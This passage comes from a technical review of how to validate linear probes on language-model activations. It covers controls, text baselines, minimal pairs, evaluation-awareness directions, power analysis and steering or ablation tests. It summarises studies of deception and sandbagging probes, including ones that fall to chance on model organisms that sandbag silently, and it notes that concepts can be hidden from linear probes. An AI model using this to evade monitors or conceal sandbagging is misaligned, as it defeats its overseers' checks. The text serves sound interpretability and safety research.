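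The control also has weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table that copies each word's tag from training and guesses the most common tag for new words. This makes the task very different from natural language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags was substantially lower with a model with random weights than with the trained one. Selectivity therefore depends partly on the probe and partly on how easily the activations identify a word. Hewitt and Liang had already found that ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second but 5.4 points less selective, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

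A bigger problem for concept validity is that random labels break the correlate's link to the label as well as the concept's. The hostility-driven probe above has an AUROC of 0.99 on real labels and would have about 0.5 on labels assigned to requests at random, so it would easily pass a selectivity test. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as an indication that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, but that follows only if nothing else in the data predicts the label.

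Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for which of ten emotions a short description expressed, such as fear at meeting a mountain lion. The probe was right 63.6% of the time with real labels and 10.6% with shuffled labels, where guessing gives 10%. A classifier that only counted words reached 54.6%, so most of the probe's accuracy could come from the words in the description rather than an emotion representation, which the shuffled-label control does not rule out.

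### Baselines that see only the text

That word-counting classifier is a surface baseline. The usual version is TF-IDF followed by logistic regression, which classifies a text by its words, gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts, and does not use the model's activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets the rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats the strongest baseline, and that the difference is the number to report. Bollepally and colleagues' probe beats guessing by 53.6 points and the strongest baseline by 9.

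Comparing a probe with a text baseline can change a conclusion. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, probed five Qwen2.5 models before they answered a question, to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree in meaning. The prediction became possible at about 7% of the model's depth on average for factual questions, compared with 28% for mathematics. This difference does not by itself show that the models recall facts early, because at the layer where the signal first appeared, the probe failed to beat a TF-IDF baseline in 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual task. For the 7-billion-parameter chat model on questions about popular subjects, the probe's AUROC at layer 1 was 0.796 and the baseline's was 0.838. Probes at the best layer did beat the baseline in every reported combination,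 but Ghosh and colleagues had excluded combinations in which no layer did.

A probe can appear to add more than it does if the baseline is trained on few labels. Lee and Kondor's TF-IDF baseline for detecting toxic text reached an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. The baseline also needs access to all the text the probe's activations depend on, including any answer the model has written. In Villuri and colleagues' free-text test, visible features of the answer matched or beat the probes. For some concepts, the activations clearly add something. On sentiment, Lee and Kondor's probe reached 0.97 and TF-IDF 0.83, a gap they attribute to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine.

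A related control fits the same probe to the token embeddings, before any layer has processed them. The control tests different things depending on how the probe combines tokens. Bollepally and colleagues averaged activations over the whole description, and an average of token embeddings carries little more information than a list of the words used. Their embedding probe scored 54.5%, almost the same as TF-IDF. Ghosh and colleagues read only the last token of the prompt, which in a chat template is normally the same for every question, so an embedding probe should score at chance and a higher score indicates a leak. They required an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.60 and dropped one combination that scored 0.634. That combination used the base model, which received raw text without a template, so its last tokens may have varied with the question.

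A tie between a probe and a text classifier does not prove that the probe is reading words. If every harmful request in a dataset contains the word "bomb" and no harmless one does, the text classifier scores perfectly and no probe can beat it, however well the model represents harm. A probe could also beat a classifier based on word counts by detecting tone or genre, so a win does not prove that the probe detects the concept.

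Testing a probe on inputs with misleading cues is more informative than either result. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a query requires, then tested them on 220 queries whose wording suggests the wrong capabilities.

| Classifier | Ordinary queries | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
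| Short word sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings from a separate model | 84.1% | 37.3% |

On the misleading queries, the probe's lead over the best text classifier grew from 8 points to almost 22, so the probe was using something the text classifiers missed. But the probe also lost a third of its accuracy. Either it had relied partly on the same cues as the classifiers or the misleading queries were harder in other ways, and the table doesn't show which.

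### Holding out whole families of inputs

Another way to expose a correlate is to test the probe on a data source not used in training. This matters most when the classes come from different sources. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took deductive problems from one benchmark, inductive problems from a second and abductive problems (choosing the best explanation) from a third. A linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But because each type came from a single benchmark, the probe could have relied on differences between the benchmarks in style, subject and number of answer options.

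Sahoo and colleagues then subtracted whatever part of the activations they could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that format accounted for all of the separation. That conclusion is too strong, because subtracting the benchmark here also subtracts the label, so accuracy had to fall to chance even if the model does represent types of reasoning. We therefore can't tell from these data whether it does. We might be able to tell with several benchmarks for each type of reasoning, in overlapping formats.

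*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes for the intent behind a prompt on 29 datasets, each time training on 28 and testing on the one left out. Only seven of the datasets contained both classes, so recognising the dataset was usually enough to know the label. The paper concludes that the probes learn a mixture of intent and surface features. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used the same method on probes for how well a language learner writes. Exams set different topics at different levels, so a probe can predict skill from the topic, and the probes did not generalise to new collections of essays.

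As the paper on learners notes, holding out a collection penalises a probe for using topic but does not stop it from learning topic. To prevent that, the training data has to vary the correlate independently of the concept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier work in which a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixed truth with whether a sentence was affirmative or negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separated the two. Held-out families also share some correlates with the training families. If polite harmful requests are rare in all 29 datasets, leaving one out will not reveal that a probe depends on hostility.

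### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the concept. Klein applied the same idea to a correlate, gender, by swapping one word in a biography. Pairs remove differences in topic, length and source, but they rarely isolate the concept completely. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* compares versions of a worked problem with and without an error. The versions still differ in the altered value, whose digits, units or size could reveal the label, so the paper also tests probes on types of error absent from their training.

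Pairs that vary an instruction have a more serious weakness. The two classes for Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe differ only in the system prompt, so the probe might detect the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tested probes of this kind on inserted responses that made no claim and so contained no lie. The probes still separated the two instructions. On responses that the models wrote themselves, such probes did not consistently rank lies above truthful answers.

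*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that changing the system prompt used to train a deception probe matters more than changing the facts it is trained on. The paper takes this to mean that the probes track the intent to deceive. But a probe that tracked the instruction in the prompt would also be more sensitive to the prompt than to the facts, so the finding doesn't favour either interpretation.

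The reverse kind of pair keeps the surface features and removes the concept. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran two existing deception probes on text that looks deceptive but isn't meant to deceive: sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", a medieval peasant's beliefs, and a deceptive line that the model merely recites or translates. The probes often raised false alarms. Gupta and colleagues recommend routinely testing probes for deceptive intent against honest mistakes and sarcasm. Whether an alarm counts as an error depends on what the probe is meant to detect. "Wrong answers only" produces false statements, so an alarm there would be correct for a probe advertised as a detector of falsehood. Researchers therefore have to state what the concept excludes before they can build the test.

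### Removing the evidence from the text

For safety monitoring, the most worrying correlate is text that openly describes the behaviour, because probes are meant to catch behaviour that the text doesn't reveal. When researchers evaluate monitors that read only text, they normally filter out tokens that give the answer away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applied the same standard to probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out evidence such as a system prompt that asks for the behaviour, or reasoning in which the model describes it, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

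The study also built model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a behaviour so they can study it. These models showed the behaviour but never put it into words.

| Behaviour | AUROC with textual evidence | AUROC on model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |

For sandbagging, the probe did no better than guessing in the case where a monitor is most needed. The model organisms don't isolate the text as the cause, though, because a model trained to underperform may do so through a different internal mechanism from a model told to underperform. A probe fitted to one could then miss the other even if neither the probe nor the model relied on the wording. Filtering tokens avoids this problem because the behaviour stays the same, and it lowers the probe's performance enough to make an unfiltered AUROC a poor guide to performance on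 silent behaviour.

*The Illusion of Intent*, also from ICML, reports a more extreme result for probes that detect malicious intent. Removing the most predictive words took their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, which the paper attributes to dependence on keywords. Losing the keywords alone should lower a probe's AUROC only to 0.5. Below 0.10, a probe is ranking nearly every harmless prompt above nearly every malicious one, as the hostility-driven probe does when the correlation reverses. The edited prompts must have contained some cue that the probes associated with the wrong class, possibly one that the editing created. The result is good evidence that the probes respond to surface features, but it doesn't measure how much they had learned about intent. The paper's second test is better because it pairs malicious and harmless prompts that share vocabulary. Ordinary probes did poorly there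 too, and training on such pairs improved them in a small pilot.

A probe can sometimes detect a behaviour that the text does not spell out. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a matched pair of cases in which a large Qwen model received a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. In one case the hint was correct, and in the other it led the model to argue for a wrong answer. Neither visible answer mentioned the hint. The model's reasoning did, but it was no longer in the transcript when the probe ran. The probe read a one-word reply, "Yes", that was true in the first case and a lie in the second. It scored the lie above all 197 honest cases for that model and the honest reply below all 197 deceptive ones. This is a single illustrative pair, and a probe for wrong answers would also separate it, but it shows that a probe can still detect a difference after the text is filtered.

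### How much of a direction comes from the prompt

The strictest pairs keep the task text identical and vary only the words around it. Researchers use such pairs to build probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and differ only in whether the framing suggests a test or ordinary use. Others have compared scores from these probes across models to see whether larger models are more aware of being tested. But there are many ways to tell a model that it is being tested, and the method doesn't specify which to use.

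Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much this choice matters. He wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed the same task text inside each framing. For each pair, he computed a difference-of-means direction in each of four Qwen2.5 models and scored it on 400 separate prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The score is the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, so 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect separation.

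Three of the pairs use the same evaluation framing, in which an oversight team is watching, and differ only in what they contrast it with.

| Contrasting framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production service handling requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
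| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Awareness seems to grow with model size under the first framing and shrink under the last. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for the other 15. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, and both their values fall within Noël's range.

Each framing produces its own repeatable trend, even though a correlation over four models is fragile and could reflect noise. Noël split the test prompts into halves and computed the trends separately on each. The trends for the 36 framings agreed closely between halves, with a correlation of 0.874 after adjusting for the smaller samples.

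The directions also differ between framings. Two directions from the same framings but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different framings had a cosine of 0.37. Only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings. One task text was enough to recover a framing's direction almost exactly, so adding more tasks to a set of pairs changes the direction very little if the framing stays the same.

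To find out what the scores measure, Noël used generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Suppose four students are ranked by their essay scores. The scores vary partly because some students write better than others, which is the difference the ranking is meant to capture. They also vary because some topics are harder for everyone, which doesn't affect the ranking, and because some topics suit particular students, so the order changes with the topic. If this last kind of variation is large, setting essays on more topics will make the ranking more reliable, but having more examiners mark the same essay won't. In Noël's study, the models correspond to the students, the framings to the topics, and the test prompts to the examiners.

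The theory estimates the variance from each source and combines the estimates into a coefficient. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variance in the measured comparison that reflects stable differences between models. With k framings and n blocks of test prompts,

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × framing)/k + V(model × prompt)/n + V(residual)/(kn)]

where V(model × framing) is the variance that arises because different framings favour different models. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the total variance. For the usual design, with one framing and one sample of test prompts, the coefficient was 0.018. (It exceeds 0.8% because it leaves out variation that affects all models equally.) Researchers who want to rank models often treat 0.80 as the minimum.

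Adding test prompts without limit raises the coefficient only to 0.021. This removes the last two terms of the formula, so V(model × framing) must be about 47 times V(model). Adding framings shrinks that large term, and the coefficient then approaches 0.541. This is still below 0.80 because the model-by-prompt term remains when the sample of test prompts is fixed. Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough if models really differ as much as published scores imply.

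These figures come from four models in one family. In two other families, differences between models made up 3.2% and 13.1% of the variance, and the coefficients were 0.067 and 0.263. In all three families, framing-by-model variation was larger than the variation between models. Noël designed the framings rather than sampling them from what researchers write.

Noël also found that a word-counting classifier could separate the testing prompts from the deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, because the testing prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts were real user requests. He then adapted the random-label control to directions computed without training. Using the contrastive pairs from one of the earlier studies, he randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as positive, then computed and scored the direction as before. The resulting directions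 reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. This is partly because the scores came from the best of many layers, and even a random direction will do well at some layer.

Noël criticizes an estimator and says explicitly that this does not show that models fail to represent being evaluated. One of the earlier results survived the correction he could apply to it, with the correlation between score and size across 15 models falling only from 0.60 to 0.56. The framing problem also does not invalidate an alarm built on one fixed direction in one model, because the alarm's error rates can be measured directly. But it undermines calling that direction "evaluation awareness" when a different framing would have given a different direction. Researchers can average the directions from several framings, but they still need to report the spread between framings.

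### When concepts are correlated with each other

Auditors often fit a separate probe to each concept, which can mislead them even when every probe is accurate. Suppose a layer represents a patient's sex and nothing about income, and the audit data has equal numbers of men and women. If 80% of the men and 20% of the women have high incomes, a probe that reads sex will predict income with 80% accuracy. An auditor who tests income alone will conclude that the model represents it. Comparing patients of the same sex would show that the layer has no further information about income.

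Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, demonstrate the error in image classifiers. They trained a skin-cancer model on images with no microscope artefact, so the model could not have learned to use one. They then audited it on data in which they added the artefact to more and more of the melanoma images, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that a linear probe assigned to the artefact rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts. The model did not change, so the rise came from the audit data.

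Their alternative, ICON, analyses all the concepts together. It first finds combinations of the concepts and the model's target outcome that explain the variation in a layer's activations, and makes these combinations uncorrelated with one another. It then divides the variance each combination explains among the original concepts, assigning any shared part to the strongest contributor. It also measures the variance that none of the concepts explains, which separate probes cannot do. In the skin-cancer test, the artefact's share was less than 1% in the last two layers at every level of correlation. When the researchers trained other models to rely on the artefact, its share in the final layer was 43%.

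They also simulated images with 100 candidate concepts, only 15 of which influenced the model. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. On an error measure where 0 is exact recovery of the true importances and 1 is complete disagreement, ICON scored 0.22 at the second-to-last layer and the best of seven other methods scored 0.39. At the output, ordinary multiple regression was very slightly better than ICON.

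ICON attributes shared variance to the strongest contributor by convention. This is sensible, but if hostile wording and harm almost always occur together in the audit data, no analysis of that data can establish which of them the layer represents, and ICON may attribute the variance to the wrong one. It also can't identify a correlate that nobody listed, although a large unexplained share suggests that something is missing or that the model stores a listed concept nonlinearly. Rane and colleagues tested the method on image models, where they could insert an artefact at will. The equivalent for a language model is to write polite harmful requests and hostile harmless ones until the two features are no longer correlated.

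## What a failed probe shows about a model

A linear probe can do no better than guessing even when the model represents a concept. The test set may be too small to tell a weak signal from chance, too few of the inputs may carry the concept, or the model may store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. So an auditor who wants to certify that a hiring model's activations carry no information about an applicant's gender needs more evidence than a failed probe.

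In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) analyze how the data can make a probe fail. In their opening example, an auditor probes a model for gender. On pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the probe's AUROC is 1. For the same model, it is 0.70 on a corpus where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute. On a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions, it is 0.55, which could easily be chance.

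### Separation and purity

Hai and Li describe the problem with two numbers. The separation, s, is the distance between the two class means in units of the spread within a class. If the scores along a direction average 5 for one class and 3 for the other, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the separation along that direction is 4. For whole activations,

s² = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ is the covariance within each class. This is the separation along the Fisher discriminant, the best direction available. The purity, α, is the share of inputs that carry any evidence of the concept. "The nurse finished her shift" carries evidence of gender, and "The meeting starts at nine" does not.

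Their model assumes that the marked inputs of each class form a Gaussian cloud, and that both clouds have the same covariance. Unmarked inputs form a third cloud of the same shape, halfway between the other two, and their labels have nothing to do with their activations. The best possible AUROC is then

α²·Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Since AUROC compares a random positive input with a random negative one, each term covers one kind of pair:

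- Both inputs carry the signal, with probability α². Their scores are centred s apart. Each score has variance 1, so their difference has standard deviation √2, and the positive input scores higher with probability Φ(s/√2).
- Only one input carries the signal, with probability 2α(1 − α). The other score is centred halfway between the classes, so the gap is s/2.
- Neither input carries the signal, with probability (1 − α)². The comparison is a coin toss.

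With s = 8 and α = 0.3, the three terms are 0.09 × 1.000, 0.42 × 0.998 and 0.49 × 0.5, which add up to an AUROC of about 0.75. If every input carried the signal, the AUROC would be 1.0. Increasing the separation s would barely help, because the AUROC cannot exceed 0.755 at 30% purity.

Under these assumptions, the best linear score already ranks inputs by how likely they are to be positive, so the formula's limit applies to every classifier, however flexible.

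A probe can score an AUROC of 0.75 even if it detects the concept almost perfectly in inputs that contain evidence of it, because other inputs labeled positive may contain none. If the auditor can identify the inputs with evidence, testing on those alone removes this effect. That is harder when labels apply to whole documents and nobody knows which passages contain the evidence.

### Six models and four kinds of bias

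Hai and Li tested the formula on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT-base and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of gender, race, religion and age, they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in a marker such as "man" or "woman". They also wrote unmarked versions with "person" or "individual" and labeled them at random.

With only marked sentences, the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and bias. With 300 sentences at 30% purity, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the formula's maximum of about 0.755. Some shortfall is expected because a probe trained on so few sentences won't find the best direction. Over a range of purities, the formula's average error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst.

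This is a limited test of the formula, because the estimated separations ran from 8 to 40 and the formula gives almost the same curve for any s above about 6.6. The results therefore support the counting of pairs more than they support the role of s. When Hai and Li instead chose the s that best fitted each curve, most values were between 3 and 6, well below the direct estimates.

Paraphrasing the sentences with a language model does test the separation, s. The estimate of s fell by about half in most cases, and from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in Qwen. At s = 2.8, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.977 for fully marked pairs, and the probe reached 0.984.

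The perfect scores on marked pairs also hide large differences in separation (s). AUROC is already 0.998 at s = 4, so a model with s = 8 and one with s = 40 get nearly identical scores. Because the marker is a visible word, a classifier that only counted words should do about as well as the probe.

The assumption that unmarked text carries no signal is doubtful outside the experiment. Hai and Li used gender probes trained only on marked sentences to score 160 unmarked sentences about occupations that are mostly male or mostly female. The probes ranked the sentences by occupational stereotype with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87, depending on the model. The main experiment assigned labels at random, which kept this from affecting its results. When they made 75% of the labels agree with the stereotype, the AUROC at low purity levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 instead of falling to 0.5. Counting explicit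 markers in a real corpus can therefore understate how much of the text carries the signal.

### How much data a null result needs

Even if a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, its AUROC on a finite sample will rarely be exactly 0.5. With n held-out examples, half from each class, the standard deviation of that AUROC is about 1/√(3n). For n = 100 that is 0.058, so the auditor's 0.55 was less than one standard deviation above chance.

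To plan an audit, one chooses how often it may report a signal that isn't there and how often it may miss one that is. Let z₁ and z₂ be the matching normal quantiles, which are both 1.645 for error rates of 5%. The true AUROC must then exceed 0.5 by at least (z₁ + z₂)/√(3n). When the signal is small, the purity formula exceeds 0.5 by about αs/(2√π). Setting the two equal gives the lowest purity that the audit can reliably detect:

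α* ≈ 2.05·(z₁ + z₂)/(s·√n)

For s = 1, n = 1,000 and error rates of 5%, this is 2.05 × 3.29/31.6, or about 0.21. If fewer than about 21% of the inputs carry the signal, the audit will miss it more than 5% of the time.

This approximation assumes a small signal. The full purity formula gives a similar value in this example, 0.22, but for s = 8 it gives 0.062 while the approximation gives 0.027. Once s passes about 6, almost every pair with a marked input is already in the right order, so more separation hardly lowers the threshold.

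Using the full formula, one can also work out how many held-out examples an audit needs at 5% error rates.

| Purity | Best AUROC, s = 1 | Examples needed, s = 1 | Best AUROC, s = 8 | Examples needed, s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.760 | about 50 | 1.000 | under 20 |
| 30% | 0.581 | about 540 | 0.754 | about 60 |
| 10% | 0.527 | about 4,800 | 0.595 | about 400 |
| 3% | 0.508 | about 53,000 | 0.529 | about 4,200 |

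At low purity, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the purity, so finding inputs that are more likely to carry the concept often takes less work than collecting more of the same.

These figures assume the auditor already has the best direction. On simulated data, trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the threshold purity, which corresponds to roughly four to six times as many examples. Cross-validation, which scores each example with a probe trained on the others, adds noise. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on data with no signal and found that the AUROC varied 17% to 31% more than the simple formula predicts. They allow for 40% more variation, which roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

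Switching to a nonlinear probe usually makes a small audit worse. Across 72 combinations of model, bias and purity, each with 300 examples, a small neural network had a median AUROC 0.015 below the linear probe's, and a kernel classifier's was 0.068 below. The neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four cases, three of them on BERT.

### Encodings that a flat boundary cannot read

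With enough data and enough marked inputs, a linear probe can still fail because of how the model arranges the concept.

Curvature can weaken a linear probe without making it fail completely. A linear probe measures straight-line distances between activations, and two classes on a curved surface can be much closer in a straight line than along the surface. Similarly, places on opposite sides of the Earth are about 20,000 km apart over the ground but only 12,700 km apart through it. The straight-line distance between two points on a sphere can't exceed the diameter, so for a given amount of noise, a linear probe's AUROC has an upper limit, which is lower for smaller spheres.

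Hai and Li's formula for this ceiling matched simulated spheres to within 0.013. A nonlinear detector could in principle do better, but when the noise ran in every direction, even a detector given the true sphere recovered none of the loss. Because their curvature estimates are off by 20% to 30%, Hai and Li treat the ceiling as a possible mechanism in real language models, not a measured quantity.

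A linear probe fails completely when no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that this happens if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The theorem covers every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that class's average score. If the means are equal, every class has the same average score, so guessing that score for every input does at least as well as the probe. If the means differ, a probe can improve on the best constant by adding a small weight along the difference between them.

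*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score's AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when the two classes have equal means. For example, if four positive examples score 3, −1, −1 and −1 and every negative example scores 0, both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.25. Logistic regression fitted to those examples would still give them all the same score.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, set *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* in July 2026. It trained a small classifier to predict eight features of a short text, such as whether the text mentions a food or a country. Contestants had to find the one feature that a linear probe misses because a certain layer, with 64 numbers per text, does not represent it linearly.

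The feature was "country". A linear probe for it had an AUROC of 0.487, and a small nonlinear probe reached 0.987. For each of the other seven features, a linear probe scored at least 0.995. The layer stores food and country along nearly the same direction. The sign of the projection shows whether the text mentions a food, and its size shows whether the text mentions a country. In simplified numbers:

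| The text mentions | Projection p | p² |
|---|---|---|
| A food and a country | 1 | 1 |
| A food only | 3 | 9 |
| A country only | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | −3 | 9 |

The average projection is 0 both with and without a country, so a linear probe has no difference in means to fit. Squaring the projection separates the two cases. In the real classifier, the squared projection alone predicted whether a country was present with an AUROC of 0.976.

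BlueDot designed the puzzle to have such a feature, so it shows that these encodings are possible but not how common they are. Linear probes also failed at only one layer. They could read country at the layers just before and after, so an audit of every layer would have found it. But a developer could hide a concept more thoroughly. After a similar classifier was trained against a linear adversary, a linear probe read country with an AUROC of 0.519, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.974.

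Repeating a linear probe within subgroups can expose some of these encodings. Among texts that mention a food, the projections in the table are 1 for those that also mention a country and 3 for those that don't, so a threshold of 2 separates them. He and colleagues found something similar in chest X-rays after using the LEACE method to equalise the mean activations of patients with and without a chest tube. Across all patients, an attacker using the edited activations predicted chest tubes less well than the diagnosis alone did, but among patients with the same diagnosis, the activations still revealed who had a tube.

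A nonlinear probe is a more general check than a linear one, but it needs the same controls as any flexible classifier. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied vectors that make a language model perform a task when added to its activations, in 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens could decode 61 of them, and a version with adjusted scales and offsets could decode one more. A small neural network decoded another five, and no method could decode the last five. Neither lens learns a new direction from labels, so a trained linear probe might have decoded some of the ten that both lenses missed. Without a random-label control, the neural network would also have appeared to decode one task, naming an object's colour, in all six models. It ranked the right answer in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but did as well or better on random labels.

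The case for absence is stronger when a nonlinear probe also finds nothing. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for spatial relations in the text representations of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. On the paper's index of readability, a neural network probe raised the last layer's score only from 0.066 to 0.086, while a linear classifier given only the words scored 0.359. The paper concludes that the model had lost the relation by the last layer. That conclusion is reasonable for this kind of probe, although no single nonlinear probe can rule out every encoding.

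### Reporting a null result

*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) calls a trial that finds no effect inconclusive when its confidence interval contains both zero effect and the smallest effect that would matter. It also warns against calculating a study's power afterwards from its p-value, because that adds no information. Both points apply to probes, so an auditor should choose the smallest separation and purity that would matter before running the probe.

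Suppose the auditor wants to detect separations of at least 1 in a corpus where 30% of inputs carry the signal. Under the purity formula, a separation of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.581. If the probe scores 0.50, the size of the test set determines what the auditor can report.

| Held-out examples | Approximate 95% interval | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 to 0.61 | Underpowered |
| 1,000 | 0.46 to 0.54 | Absent at this effect size |

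*Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover from tools that fail silently, reports null results from six control experiments, with differences of less than 3 percentage points. But the smallest differences the experiments could reliably detect were 17 to 23 points, so the paper says the results do not show equivalence.

The sample size must be the number of independent cases. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, treats a null result as a "bounded absence" only for effects larger than the smallest one the design could detect. In one case, the smallest detectable effect was 0.335 standard deviations, and the interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139. But the calculation used 195 test items from only 75 prompts, and Nadaf notes that counting prompts instead of items weakens the conclusion. An audit that takes many sentences from each of a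 few documents has the same problem.

The interval also applies only to the probe that the auditor trained, which may have missed a direction that a better probe would find. The auditor can test for this by planting a signal and checking whether the method detects it. Nadaf looked for directions along which a model's loss was unusually flat and found an exponent of about 2 everywhere, which means ordinary curvature. The same method gave 4.00 on a planted flat direction, so it could have found one. A bias auditor can similarly mix marked sentences into the corpus at 30% purity and check that the whole procedure detects them. Strong markers are easy to detect, so the planted signal should be about as weak as the smallest one of interest.

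If the audit passes that check, the auditors might write: "At the layers tested, on 1,000 held-out texts of which 30% carry the signal, we found no linearly readable gender information with a separation of 1 or more." If the interval still includes 0.581, they should call the result "underpowered" and state how many examples would settle the question.

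## Testing use by pushing along or removing the probe's direction

A probe may correctly detect a concept that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model's behaviour depends on the concept, researchers edit the activations and check whether the behaviour changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses for such tests.

The two simplest tests need nothing but the probe direction. Scale w to length 1. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activation,

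h′ = h + a·w

and ablation removes the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

Steering raises every input's probe score by the same amount, a. Ablation makes w·h zero for every input, so the probe gives them all the same score. In both tests, the later layers then run as usual on the edited activation.

### Why a push can succeed where removal fails

Suppose for simplicity that everything after the edited layer is linear, so the model refuses when the margin m = u·h is positive, where u, like w, has length 1. Steering changes the margin by a(u·w), and ablation changes it by −(w·h)(u·w).

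Now suppose a probe mostly detects hostile wording, so its direction w has a cosine of only 0.1 with u. The model refuses a request with a margin of 2, and the request's component along w is 3. Ablating w lowers the margin by 0.3, so the model still refuses. Steering along w with a = −25 instead lowers the margin by 2.5, so the model complies, but this push is more than eight times the size of the original component. A push of 2.5 along u would have been enough.

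A successful steering test therefore shows that a push of that size along w is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on w, because almost any direction overlaps slightly with u. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with u, so a push of about 160 along it, with the right sign, would also make the model comply. A failed steering test is weak evidence that the model doesn't use w if the push was too small to matter.

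If ablation changes the behaviour, the component along w affected it on those inputs. If it doesn't, the model can produce the behaviour without that component, but perhaps only because it has a second copy of the information or because later layers rebuild what ablation removed.

Ablating the probe's direction can also push activations along it. Suppose w·h averages 5 on requests the model refuses and 3 on requests it answers. Setting w·h to 0 moves every request below the normal range for either class, and that shift could itself cause a drop in refusals. Setting it to its overall average, 4, removes the difference between the classes without this shift.

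### Amnesic probing and concept erasure

Testing use by removal goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which studied BERT, an older model that predicts words from their context. They removed a property such as part of speech with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier for the property, removes the directions it uses from the activations, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier beats guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

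The table shows results at the last layer, where BERT could see the word it was predicting and got about 94% right before any edit.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
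| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

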